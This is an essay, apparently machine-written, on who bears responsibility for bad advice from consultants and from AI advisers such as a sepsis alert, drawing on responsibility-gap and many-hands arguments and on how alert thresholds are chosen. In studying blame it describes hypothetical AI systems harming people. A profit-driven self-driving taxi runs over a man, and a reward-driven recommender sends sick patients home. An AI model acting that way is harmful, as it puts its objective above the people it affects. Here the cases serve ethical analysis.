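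But suppose the finance director had independently urged the manager to dismiss Marek, and either recommendation would have been enough. The manager would still have dismissed him if only one of them had recommended it, so the test clears both. Honoré thinks advice often raises this problem, because many reasons bear on a decision and it can be impossible to know whether removing one would have changed it. The test used for the sepsis alert, based on sets of sufficient conditions, deals better with the two advisers. Its critics reply that it relies on generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes, and that human decisions don't follow such settled patterns. In practice, it may be enough to ask whether the consultant's report was one of the reasons the manager acted on.

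Meaning no harm doesn't clear the consultant if she should have been more careful. She intended the manager to dismiss Marek, since she recommended it, though she didn't intend the dismissal to be unjust. Blomberg mentions a case from the philosopher Holly Smith in which a doctor negligently fails to tell a colleague that a traditional treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and an infant suffers. Smith blames the first doctor for the harm, and Blomberg also blames that doctor for the colleague's use of the treatment. The consultant's failure to ask about the login seems similar, since she could have found out by walking over to the accounts desk.

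In an office, the excuse people are most likely to give is role, that the consultant's job was to advise and the manager's was to decide. Thompson, in *Restoring Responsibility*, accepts that advisers, judges and legislators have different obligations, but he thinks the same basic concept of responsibility applies to all of them. A role can limit what someone has to answer for. Nobody hired the consultant to check Marek's contract, so it's not her fault if the manager gave him too little notice. But she was hired to find out who was making the mistakes, so she has to answer for what she concluded about that.

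Thompson also thinks people carry their responsibility from one role to the next. Dobel gives the example of Abe Beame, who was mayor of New York during a fiscal crisis. Thompson doesn't really blame Beame for the measures he had to take as mayor, but does blame him for a large part of the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director. Similarly, if the consultant had once worked at the wholesaler and introduced the shared login herself, she couldn't disown it by saying she was now only an adviser.

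Thompson's chapter is about one kind of adviser, and he suspects that a general theory would have to be built from studies of particular kinds. But one point from his conclusion applies widely. The fact that an adviser didn't make the decision is at most part of a reason for saying she isn't responsible.

### When the advisee accepts the reasons

The philosopher David Archard describes a narrower case in which the person who acted bears the blame. In this limiting case, the person advised acts solely on reasons that the adviser supplied, and accepts those reasons. Archard's reasoning is presumably that by accepting the reasons, the advisee makes them his own. Archard is writing about philosophers who publish practical recommendations, and he generally criticises their excuses, such as the plea that the advice wouldn't have made any difference.

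This is a good answer to a manager who says "those were her reasons, not mine", since he read them and found them convincing. It's less clear that it excuses the consultant. The manager accepted both that Marek had made fourteen mistakes and that fourteen mistakes of this sort justify dismissing someone. He was at least as well placed as the consultant to judge whether the penalty was fair, and if a warning would have been enough, he should have seen that. But he took her word that the mistakes were Marek's. She had been through the records and he hadn't, so it would be odd if his believing her excused her error.

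So Archard's case seems to work well for judgments that advisees can make themselves, but badly for facts that only the adviser has examined. A lot of expert advice consists of such facts. For example, a patient can decide whether a 5% risk is worth taking, but she can hardly check whether the 5% figure is correct.

### Acting together

Wiland thinks that an adviser and an advisee sometimes act together, as two people do when they play a duet. He uses this idea to address a puzzle about moral worth. Someone who does the right thing only because a wiser person told them to doesn't understand why it's right, so their action seems less admirable. Wiland answers that the adviser understands the reasons and the advisee acts, so together they do the right thing for the right reason.

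Wiland's main example is a version of the trolley problem. You are on a runaway trolley and can save five people by turning it, but only by killing one other person. You know all the facts and can't decide. Sophie, who is sitting next to you and can't use her injured arms, firmly advises you to turn, and you do. Assuming this was right, Wiland says that you saved the five and that you and Sophie also saved them together. It would make sense for a survivor to thank you both. But it would be very odd to say that the two of you moved your arm. Joint action fits descriptions of what the pair achieved better than descriptions of the movements one of them made to achieve it.

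Wiland builds up to this with more familiar cases. Two people can go for a walk together without having a group name or a decision procedure. An orchestra's conductor makes no sound but is part of the orchestra, so merely directing others can be a way of taking part. In criminal law, someone who orders a robbery is usually guilty of robbery if the order is carried out, and many legal systems treat advising a crime like ordering it. A United States statute, for example, punishes as a principal anyone who "counsels" or "commands" an offence. Wiland thinks the best explanation is that the person who orders or advises a crime commits it together with the person who carries it out.

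Wiland limits the claim to what he calls full-blooded advice, in which the adviser invites the other person to rely on her. "If I were you I'd do it, but do what you want" doesn't count. He concentrates on advisees who are undecided and act soon after getting the advice. He admits that the idea is "a bit weird", and he doesn't think the joint action can always be attributed to the adviser as an individual. But he says that an adviser who is trusted and mistaken is "on the hook for what has been done".

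The theory gives different results for different versions of the dismissal. Suppose the manager knows everything in the report, can't make up his mind and asks the consultant what to do. She says "let him go", and he does. Only the manager signed the letter, but on Wiland's view the two of them arguably dismissed Marek together. If a survivor can thank both you and Sophie, then presumably Marek can complain about both the manager and the consultant. If the manager had already decided and just wanted a report to show the board, it's much harder to see them as acting together. Wiland concedes this for advisees who were already leaning towards what they were advised to do.

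The legal evidence is weaker than Wiland suggests. He argues that someone who orders a robbery must be a robber because of joint action, since that person isn't guilty of robbery if his underling ignores the order. But if the underling ignores the order, there is no robbery for anyone to be guilty of. If the robbery happens, a simpler explanation of his guilt is that he wanted it, expected his order to lead to it, and was right. That explanation would also cover people who advise robbery, but not the honest consultant, who didn't want an innocent clerk to lose his job.

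### Full blame for someone else's free choice

Blomberg develops the simpler explanation into a general argument. He compares two ways in which a man called Stringer might kill an enemy, Mouzone. In one case, Stringer shoots at him, with an 80% chance of killing him, and succeeds. In the other, Stringer tells a notorious robber, Omar, that Mouzone murdered Omar's partner. This is true. Stringer expects, again with 80% probability, that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and will succeed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing in this case as he is when he shoots:

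1. People directly control only their decisions and bodily movements. Stringer controls his finger in the shooting, and his lips and vocal cords when he talks to Omar.
2. Suppose someone is to blame for an action because he intended it to have a certain result and could foresee that it probably would. If the result comes about in roughly the way he intended and foresaw, he is also to blame for the result and for bringing it about.
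3. This holds whether the action leads to the result through a bullet or through another person's free decision.
4. So Stringer is fully to blame for Omar's killing of Mouzone.

Blomberg uses "fully" to mean that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the badness of what he intended and foresaw, not that Stringer alone is to blame. Omar is presumably fully to blame too, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's.

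Step 2 won't persuade people who think blame can't depend on luck. A bird might have flown in front of the bullet, and on their view Stringer can't deserve more blame just because it didn't. Blomberg assumes, without arguing for it here, that people can be to blame for results they don't completely control, as we normally do when we blame someone for a killing and not just for moving a finger.

Other critics would reject step 3 because people are less predictable than guns. Omar might see a police car and go home. Blomberg replies that what matters is whether Stringer can foresee what Omar will do. Someone who knows Omar well may find a chain of events quite predictable even if it looks fragile to most people. Blomberg also thinks the autonomy doctrine might still be good law, because courts have a limited ability to find out what the first person foresaw. That concession seems sensible,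 and it doesn't weaken his moral argument.

Now suppose the consultant is malicious. Marek once questioned her invoices, and she wants him gone. She learns that he has applied for a job with a competitor, and she knows that the manager dismisses anyone he considers disloyal. So she tells the manager about the application. What she says is true, the manager thinks it's a good reason to dismiss Marek, and he does so freely. This looks like Archard's limiting case, in which the manager bears the blame. According to Blomberg's argument, the consultant and the manager are both fully to blame.

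These verdicts conflict only if blaming the manager leaves less blame for the consultant. If Blomberg is right that blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided, the limiting case shows that the manager has no excuse, but clearing the consultant would take a further argument, and it's hard to think of a good one. She used the manager's temper to get rid of Marek, and it would be strange to tell Marek that she had done nothing to him.

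Most bad advice isn't malicious, though, and Blomberg says much less about carelessness. He thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong is responsible for the wrong but less than fully to blame for it. He doesn't work out how much less. His argument suggests moderate blame for the consultant who forgot to ask about the login, but we have to estimate how much from how easily she could have checked and how serious a dismissal is.

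### Marek's complaint

The argument from free choice is most convincing when bad advice harms only the person who takes it, as when someone asks a chatbot about their own headache. Marek, like the sepsis patient, chose neither the adviser nor the advice.

Suppose the consultant's contract states that the client takes full responsibility for all decisions based on her report. That may well stop the manager from complaining about her, but it doesn't stop Marek, who never signed the contract. The manager's free choice can weaken his own complaint against the consultant, but he has no authority to waive Marek's. Premise 3 is appealing partly because it conflates the two complaints.

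Blomberg and Wiland both use examples with third parties, since Mouzone and the people on the track neither gave nor took advice. But they don't contrast these examples with advice that harms only the advisee, so the point about complaints adds to their arguments. It fits easily with Blomberg's account, because the blame he describes depends on what someone intended and foresaw, which an agreement between adviser and advisee doesn't change.

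Marek can also ask the manager and the consultant different questions. He can ask the manager why fourteen double payments deserved dismissal and why nobody heard his side first, and he can ask the consultant why she thought the mistakes were his. The manager might have a fairly good answer about the mistakes ("the report looked thorough") and still be unable to explain why nobody heard Marek's side. If neither can answer well, Marek has a justified complaint against both.

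Responsibility also depends on what each of them knew. Dobel lists common intuitions that Thompson defends, including that people with more knowledge or access are more responsible, and that people who fight a policy are less responsible than those who push it. If the consultant had written "I haven't checked who else uses this login", she would have given the manager a reason to check, and she would have less to answer for. The manager would have more to answer for if he dismissed Marek anyway. Similarly, if she recommends a warning and he insists on dismissal, she is hardly to blame for the dismissal, although she may still be to blame for the false accusation.

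### A score with no reasons attached

Suppose instead that the consultant sends only a spreadsheet with an "error risk" from 0 to 100 for each employee and a recommendation to dismiss anyone above 75. Marek's score is 82, and the manager dismisses him. The spreadsheet doesn't mention the double payments or the login.

Archard's limiting case no longer applies, because the manager has received no reasons about Marek that he could accept. When Marek asks what he did wrong, the manager can only tell him that he scored 82. The manager might have a reason to trust the consultant, such as finding that 17 of her last 20 recommendations were sound. He can properly adopt that reason, and he has to answer for relying on it. But the other three were wrong, and nothing in the spreadsheet would help him see whether her recommendation about Marek was wrong too.

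It seems a modest inference from Archard's case that an adviser who gives no reasons can't defend herself by saying that the advisee accepted her reasons. If the consultant alone judged that Marek's work was bad enough to dismiss him, she has to answer for that judgment. The manager is also responsible, because he dismissed Marek without knowing the reasons when he could have asked for them.

Bare scores also cause trouble for joint agency. Wiland's advisee can see the reasons on both sides but doesn't know how they add up, whereas the manager can't see the reasons. If the consultant bought the scoring formula from another company and doesn't know what it measures, then neither of them understands why Marek should go. Even if he deserved to be dismissed, the pair wouldn't have done the right thing for the right reason. If the consultant had added "for information only, please use your own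 judgment", her message wouldn't count as full-blooded advice on Wiland's account, but the manager, with nothing else to go on, might well have followed it anyway.

Blomberg's argument depends much more on what the adviser can foresee than on the missing reasons. A manager who weighs the evidence in a report may do any of several things, but one who dismisses everyone scoring above 75 is about as predictable as a machine. If the consultant knows that he works this way, she can foresee what a score of 82 will do to Marek almost as surely as if she had written the dismissal letter herself. Leaving out the reasons may therefore make her *more* responsible, at least if she was careless about the scores.

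A judge given an unexplained risk score is in much the same position as this manager, and so is a nurse whose screen shows "sepsis risk 78%". But Marek can ask the consultant what the 82 was based on, and she can be ashamed if she doesn't know. The patient can't expect an answer or shame from the alert, so a complaint about the number has to go to someone else, unless an AI system can itself be to blame.

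## Whether the AI system or its makers can answer for the advice

If the sepsis patient complains to the people who built the system, they may say they couldn't have predicted the alert. Some philosophers think this can leave nobody responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. We normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Matthias thinks this rule fails for machines that change their own rules while in use. In his example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself after it was installed.

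Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and finds serious difficulties with each. The two arguments can be combined roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known what it would do.
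2. The developers of a learning system can't predict or control its particular outputs.
3. The people who use the system can't either.
4. The system itself can't be morally responsible.
5. So when one of these outputs causes harm, nobody is morally responsible for it.

Sparrow adds that someone must be responsible for every death in a just war. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and their relatives can't find out who killed them and why. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up learning machines, so he expects it to face the gap.

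The third premise looks false for systems that only advise, because an operator decides whether the output has any effect. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for every lethal strike would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects faster warfare to force the human out of the decision. Matthias discusses human approval in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. He says that an expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but that the system is meant for places without an expert and would be unnecessary if every machine came with one.

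That goes too far, because an alert can tell an expert which patient to examine first. But a responsibility gap can remain even when a human makes the decision. The nurse controlled the drip but not the estimate that the man probably had sepsis. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives a military example with the same structure. A soldier describes a terror suspect to a drone, the drone finds someone, and the soldier approves the shot, but a manufacturing defect has made the drone pick the wrong man. The soldier is still responsible, but most people would probably consider him less responsible than if he had used a pistol, because the false information came from the drone.

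For advisory systems, the argument for a responsibility gap depends on how good the operator's excuse is. For example, a nurse who checked everything she reasonably could may not be to blame. If the system's developer and the hospital also have good excuses, there may be a responsibility gap even though a human made the final choice.

### A responsibility test for artificial advisers

Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) argue in *Blame It on the AI?* that the system can't be responsible. In their hypothetical case, Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do nothing, he will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live for another ten years with a low quality of life. His son Adam can't decide, so he installs an app that gives moral advice, based on what it has learnt from ethics journals and Adam's own stated values, and he does what it recommends.

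Constantinescu and colleagues draw four conditions for responsibility from Aristotle, and they think the app fails all of them.

| Condition | What a responsible agent must do | Why the app fails, in their view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causation | Cause the outcome through an action that it initiates and controls | Adam chose to use the app and decides whether to follow it |
| Freedom | Act without coercion, from its own will | Training data and Adam's preferences restrict what it can recommend |
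| Knowledge | Know the relevant details of the situation | It depends on what Adam tells it and lacks the experience to ask good questions |
| Deliberation | Evaluate the moral significance of what it does | It has no moral experience or practical wisdom |

These reasons aren't equally good. Adam started the process by consulting the app, but a sepsis alert appears without the nurse asking for it. The hospital started that process when it switched the system on. On freedom, Constantinescu and colleagues compare the app to a voter who has received a death threat. But a threat makes the voter act against his own wishes, and it's unclear that the app has any wishes. The point about knowledge describes a practical limit that may not last. Chatbots now ask follow-up questions, and a hospital system could read more of a patient's record than a nurse has time to read.

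The remaining question is whether an AI system can deliberate. People who think good moral reasoning is enough may come to believe that some AI systems do. Others will think an adviser must also have lived through hard choices of its own. The sepsis model doesn't deliberate on either view, because it only computes a probability.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a reason to doubt that an AI system can be responsible, however well it reasons. A responsible agent is a proper target of praise and punishment, and there's no point in praising or punishing something that neither can affect. The chapter leaves open whether machines might one day feel pain, since if a scientist replaced your neurons one by one with microchips that did exactly the same job, it isn't obvious that you would stop feeling pain. But the hospital can only retrain the sepsis model or switch it off,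 and neither would make the model feel remorse.

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that humans always bear the responsibility when they rely on an artificial adviser. This doesn't follow from the test. If the app isn't responsible, Adam may be, or nobody may be, and the point of the gap argument is that sometimes nobody is. They are more convincing when they say that a good adviser can *increase* its user's responsibility. Someone who has a clear account of the facts and the likely consequences deserves more praise for choosing well and more blame for choosing badly. That could apply to a nurse whose screen listed the evidence for sepsis and warned that nobody had checked the patient's heart, but hardly to one who saw only "sepsis risk 78%".

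### The case for blaming the system

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems can be responsible in the attributability sense, which concerns what an action reveals about whoever did it. If a woman steps on your foot because someone pushed her, that reveals nothing about her character, but if she does it because she wants to hurt you, you can fairly call her cruel and disapprove of what she did. This kind of blame doesn't involve resentment or imply that she deserves punishment or has to explain herself.

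Their main example is a taxi driver called Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. His passengers aren't looking and turning round would cost time, so he drives over the man. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal, and it does the same thing in the same situation. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is too:

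1. An agent is blameworthy in this sense if what it does is explained by the absence of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. (An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.)
2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires. On one prominent theory, to have one is to have a learning system that treats some outcome as a reward, and Tesber's learning system treats profit that way.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
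4. This absence explains what Tesber did, because its designers could easily have given it that desire, and then it would have stopped.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy.

One obvious objection is that toddlers and dogs also lack sophisticated moral desires, and we don't blame them. Altehenger and colleagues reply that an absence explains something only if things could easily have been otherwise. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth. A dog couldn't easily have acquired a desire to avoid killing people, whereas Tesber could have. But this reply makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on how easily somebody else could have programmed it differently, which sounds more like a reason to blame the programmers.

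The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä object that engineers choose a robot's goals, so the robot is like a manipulated person. Altehenger and colleagues answer that Travis would still be ruthless if a terrible childhood, or a team of evil neuroscientists, had made him that way. Their answer seems right. Travis's history might make it unfair to punish him, but they don't claim that anyone should punish Tesber.

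Their argument probably doesn't cover the sepsis model, which doesn't pursue a goal in anything like the way Tesber does. A system that learns from rewards to recommend treatments comes closer. If its reward is the patient's survival, a bad recommendation is just a mistake. If its reward is a short and cheap stay, and it recommends sending sick people home, then on this account it might deserve to be called callous. But someone at the developer or the hospital chose that reward, and the patients would have a much more serious complaint against that person. Altehenger and colleagues allow that designers can also be blameworthy. Since attributability doesn't include a duty to explain, blaming the system wouldn't get the patient the explanation he is owed.

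### Whether a machine can stand behind its words

If machines can't be responsible, this may also affect what an operator can learn from them. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for justifying it if challenged. On this view, a machine that can't take responsibility can't assert anything, and its output doesn't give people a reason for belief in the way a witness's word does. Some philosophers call this the testimony gap.

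Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, you can infer that there is something red nearby, as you could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't told you anything, and you can't hold it to its word. You are relying on the judgment that the parrot is reliable, and some person has to vouch for that. On this view, someone such as the designer, the manufacturer or a regulator also has to vouch for a sepsis alert. They needn't be able to explain how it works if a qualified person has watched it perform well over time. But the institution may treat someone as having vouched for the system when they never did, or weren't able to.

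The alert gives the nurse some reason to suspect sepsis, even though the model can't take responsibility for it. She is right to trust a thermometer, which can't take responsibility either, but the manufacturer and the hospital's technicians answer for its accuracy. If nobody has checked the sepsis model on patients like hers, and the hospital has her sign the order, the hospital has in effect made her vouch for a number that she can't check.

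Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, finds a related gap in conversations with chatbots. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you have a complaint against me that your neighbours don't have. Many philosophers say that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for the company behind it. Löhr accepts this for shopping. If you order chocolate from Amazon through Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. You ask it to turn on the oven at six, and you come home to cold food. Since the device is still learning and isn't defective, Löhr thinks that neither Amazon nor anyone else is responsible for this particular failure. He says we can either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude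 that chatbots don't really speak.

The proxy view fits the ward screen better than it fits Löhr's Alexa, because people at the developer or the hospital wrote the words "Start antibiotics and intravenous fluids" and decided when they would appear. The view is harder to apply to a chatbot that composes its own advice, but Löhr excuses the company too readily. The company sold a product that it knew would make mistakes for a year. The buyer may have accepted those mistakes, but a patient whom the product assesses has not.

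Advice about a third party raises a further difficulty. The obligations Löhr describes are owed to the listener, who here is the nurse receiving the alert. If anyone could be held to the alert's words, the complaint would therefore be hers. The patient's complaint has to rest instead on the duties that the developer and the hospital have towards the people their system assesses.

### The problem of many hands

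Dozens of people may have influenced a single alert, including engineers, testers, a purchasing committee and whoever set the threshold. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to what an organisation does, it's hard to identify who is responsible for the result.

Difficulty in dividing responsibility among several people is different from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

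Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible much more often than people usually assume. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one member of an organisation, it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible for what they all did. He also thinks an executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. For example, she should expect staff to neglect safety if she rewards them for finishing quickly. Describing the outcome more precisely also helps. It may be hard to say who caused the patient's week in intensive care, but easier to say who decided not to test the model on people with heart failure.

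Thompson's point about kinds of mistake is a serious problem for the gap argument. Matthias says that errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error, but if so, the makers know that there will be some. They can predict that some patients will get false sepsis alerts, though not which ones, and that extra fluid is dangerous for a weak heart. That's enough to give them a duty to take precautions.

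*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter treats the user of an AI system as the most obvious counterpart of this driver. The comparison fits the nurse badly, because she didn't choose the system and probably can't do her job without it. The managers who bought the system and the company that sold it are closer to the driver. The chapter also accepts that nobody may be responsible if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

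Thompson admits that his approach has a limit too. Even after we have blamed everyone as much as they deserve, the total blame may seem far too small for a disaster. He therefore wants organisations to appoint people to find and correct structural faults, so that we know whom to blame if they fail.

### Responsibility abundance

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He is concerned with answerability, which he, like Duff, thinks doesn't require fault. On his account, you are answerable for a harm if you caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

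Kiener takes his main example from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to dismiss it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took, even if they know it already. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thinks a reason doesn't disappear when you fail to act on it. If you don't take your children to the beach today, you should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, and the next best thing he can do is answer to the family.

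Engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users all have duties to guard against the harm that an AI system might do. When it does harm someone, many of them will have contributed and are therefore answerable. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, but doesn't remove it. But we can't realistically question everybody, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone suitable to take responsibility voluntarily, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable.

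Kiener and the gap theorists could both be right if many people have to explain themselves but none of them deserves blame. Kiener replies that there is a gap only where responsibility is needed and missing. We don't say there is a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. Once people have answered properly for what they did, he doesn't see why we would also need to blame them, unless their answers reveal a fault.

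Whether this works seems to depend on the kind of harm. Sparrow's aircraft does something that would be a war crime if a human did it, so it's natural to feel that someone must have done wrong. A false sepsis alert is more like the lorry accident. If everyone was careful, it's hard to see what blaming them would achieve.

### Two versions of the sepsis case

Suppose the patient had been taking a new antiviral drug that raises one of the blood values the model uses. Nobody knew about this effect, which pushed his score over the threshold. The developer had tested the model on people with heart failure, and the hospital had trained its nurses to check for heart failure. The nurse checked, but no doctor had diagnosed his heart condition and she could see no sign of it.

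The gap theorists are right that nobody is to blame here. But that is a gap only if someone ought to be blamed, and it's hard to name anyone the man should resent. Kiener's view is more useful to him. The nurse can tell him what she checked, the hospital can explain why it bought the system, and the developer can explain how it tested the model. He can't realistically track down forty people from a hospital bed, so the hospital should probably take responsibility for getting him the answers. He also needs those answers to find out whether the error was unforeseeable, since the developer would have an obvious motive to say that it was.

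Now suppose there was no new drug. Six months earlier, another hospital had told the developer that the model had flagged three patients with heart failure who didn't have sepsis, and that the fluids had seriously harmed two of them. A product manager put the report on a list for the next release and didn't warn any customers.

In this version there is no gap. The developer still couldn't have predicted that night's alert, but it knew what kind of mistake the model made and which patients were in danger, and it could have sent a warning the same day. On Kiener's account, the nurse, the hospital and the developer are answerable in both versions, but in this one the product manager no longer has a good answer. A colleague might have done the same, but that doesn't help him. If the company had no procedure for urgent safety reports, its executives are to blame as well, because they should have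 expected warnings to get lost. The nurse has a better excuse than before, since a warning would have given her a reason to call a doctor first. Her free choice to start the drip doesn't clear the developer, any more than the manager's choice cleared Marek's consultant.

Many real cases probably fall between these two. Perhaps nobody warned the developer, but it had never tested the model on people with heart failure. It could truthfully say that it didn't know about the problem, but it should have checked, because many hospital patients have heart failure and the danger of giving them too much fluid is well known.

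## Whose interests the advice serves

In both versions of the sepsis case, the developer and the hospital were trying to help the patient. But an insurer may use an AI adviser to save money, and a court may use one to protect the public. To judge the advice, or the people behind it, we need to know whom it was meant to benefit.

### Loyalty to the person advised

Traditionally, advice is meant to benefit the person who receives it. Hobbes made this part of his definition of counsel. Stewart similarly argues in *The Teacher as Moral Adviser*, a 1974 doctoral thesis, that as people ordinarily use the word "advise", advising someone to do something involves considering that person's interests. In one example, the writer Llewelyn Powys tells an aspiring poet to read slowly and keep a notebook. In another, Lord Chesterfield urges his son to enjoy Berlin society in the evenings but study in the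 mornings. In both examples, the young man who gets the advice is also the one who will gain or lose by it.

A sepsis alert advises a nurse about giving fluids to a patient, so the person advised is not the person treated. The nurse has interests of her own, such as finishing her shift on time and staying out of trouble. No hospital should want an alert that served those interests, because it would appear less often late in the evening and recommend whatever her managers were least likely to punish.

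A good nurse wants her patients to recover, so an alert that helps them seems to help her too. But this is true only when the operator is on the affected person's side, and a manager deciding whether to dismiss a clerk may not be on the clerk's side.

Stewart also says that *moral* advice must at least take third parties into account. That's a sensible rule for a friend advising someone on whether to end a marriage, since the friend can care mostly about that person and still be fair to the spouse. But the rule is too weak for a sepsis alert, whose only purpose is to help the patient.

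### Patients, institutions and the public

A tool that advises clinicians is supposed to serve the patient, but its design may reflect other aims. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, urges hospital risk managers to find out why a developer built a tool, for instance to save money or to improve accuracy, and whether patients and their families share the values built into it. He compares such tools to navigation apps, which take account of distance and time but not scenery, because a program can only weigh what someone has expressed in symbols. A hospital can count the days a patient spends in bed much more easily than it can measure how frightened he will be if he goes home too early.

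An insurer's tool may serve the insurer's interests. That isn't wrong in itself, because somebody has to refuse claims for care that patients don't need, and other policyholders would otherwise pay for it. But the insurer saves money at the patient's expense, so neither the patient nor the doctor should treat the tool's output as advice in the patient's interest.

Courts use risk scores mainly to protect the public. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. The defendant's lawyer, not the score, is expected to serve his interests, but the court still owes him accuracy and fairness.

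The same system can serve different people without any change to its code. If it predicts that a woman will need 17 days in a nursing home, her daughter can use the prediction to decide when to have a ramp fitted at home, and her insurer can use it to decide when to stop paying.

### How a threshold settles a moral question

Choosing the probability at which the sepsis alert appears requires judging how bad a false alarm would be and how bad a missed case would be. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis. Let C_FP measure how bad a false alarm (a false positive) is, and C_FN how bad a missed case (a false negative) is, each compared with treating that patient correctly.

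1. If the nurse treats the patient, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that he doesn't have sepsis, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
2. If she doesn't treat him, there is a probability of *p* that he does have it, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN.
3. Treatment is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN.
4. Rearranging this gives the rule that she should treat him if *p* is greater than *p\**, where

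*p\** = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *p\** is 1/10, and the alert should appear at 10%. If the two are equally bad, it should appear at 50%. The same reasoning applies in criminal law. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

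Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are septic, and is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Septic patients caught | 30 | 45 |
| Septic patients missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 38 | 190 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 44% | 19% |

The loose threshold catches 15 more septic patients but causes 152 more false alarms, about ten for each extra catch. So it's the better choice only if missing a case is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The formula gives the same answer. Of the 167 patients whom only the loose threshold flags, 15 (9%) are septic, and *p\** is 9% when a missed case is about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

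The hospital can't determine from more data whether false alarms or missed cases are worse. A better model might make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but as long as it makes some, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more case.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alert recommends. If the recommendation is for a nurse to spend ten minutes examining the patient, 152 extra false alarms take about 25 hours of nursing time. That may well be justified for 15 septic patients, although other patients will wait longer. If the recommendation is to start fluids immediately, some of the 152 patients will have weak hearts, and the fluids could put them in intensive care.

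The same mistake can also harm some patients more than others, so a single threshold won't suit everyone. Suppose unnecessary fluids are half as bad as untreated sepsis for the man with the failing heart. His threshold should then be 0.5/1.5, or about 33%. If his probability of sepsis is 20%, an alert set at 10% will recommend fluids, which is bad advice for him even if the 20% is exactly right.

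### Who should set the costs

Any patient on a ward could be the missed case or the false alarm, so patients have a stake in both kinds of mistake. Clinicians know best what fluids do to a weak heart, but they have no special authority on how bad a week in intensive care is compared with a small risk of death. A hospital could reasonably put that question to a panel of former patients.

It's harder to find someone who can fairly weigh the two kinds of mistake when they harm different people. If a court's threshold for "high risk" is too low, it jails defendants who would have done nothing wrong, and if it's too high, other people become victims of crime. Neither group alone should decide how to weigh one mistake against the other, so it seems best for a legislature or the courts to decide in public. A developer who decides where "high risk" begins is making that choice without any authority.

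When an insurer uses such a tool, a wrong refusal harms the patient, while an unnecessary payment costs the insurer money. An insurer that decides alone how much weight to give each error therefore has a conflict of interest. If few patients challenge refusals, wrong refusals cost the insurer very little, and a tool whose threshold was based only on the insurer's costs would recommend refusing nearly everyone.

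The developer should be accountable for how well it explained the trade-off, including how many false alarms each setting produces. The deploying institution is accountable for the setting it uses, even if that is a default nobody looked at. The nurse usually can't see or change the threshold. If the patient asks why she gave him fluids on a 20% chance of sepsis, she can say that the hospital decided 20% was enough, and the hospital should be able to say who decided it and why.

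### The nH Predict lawsuit

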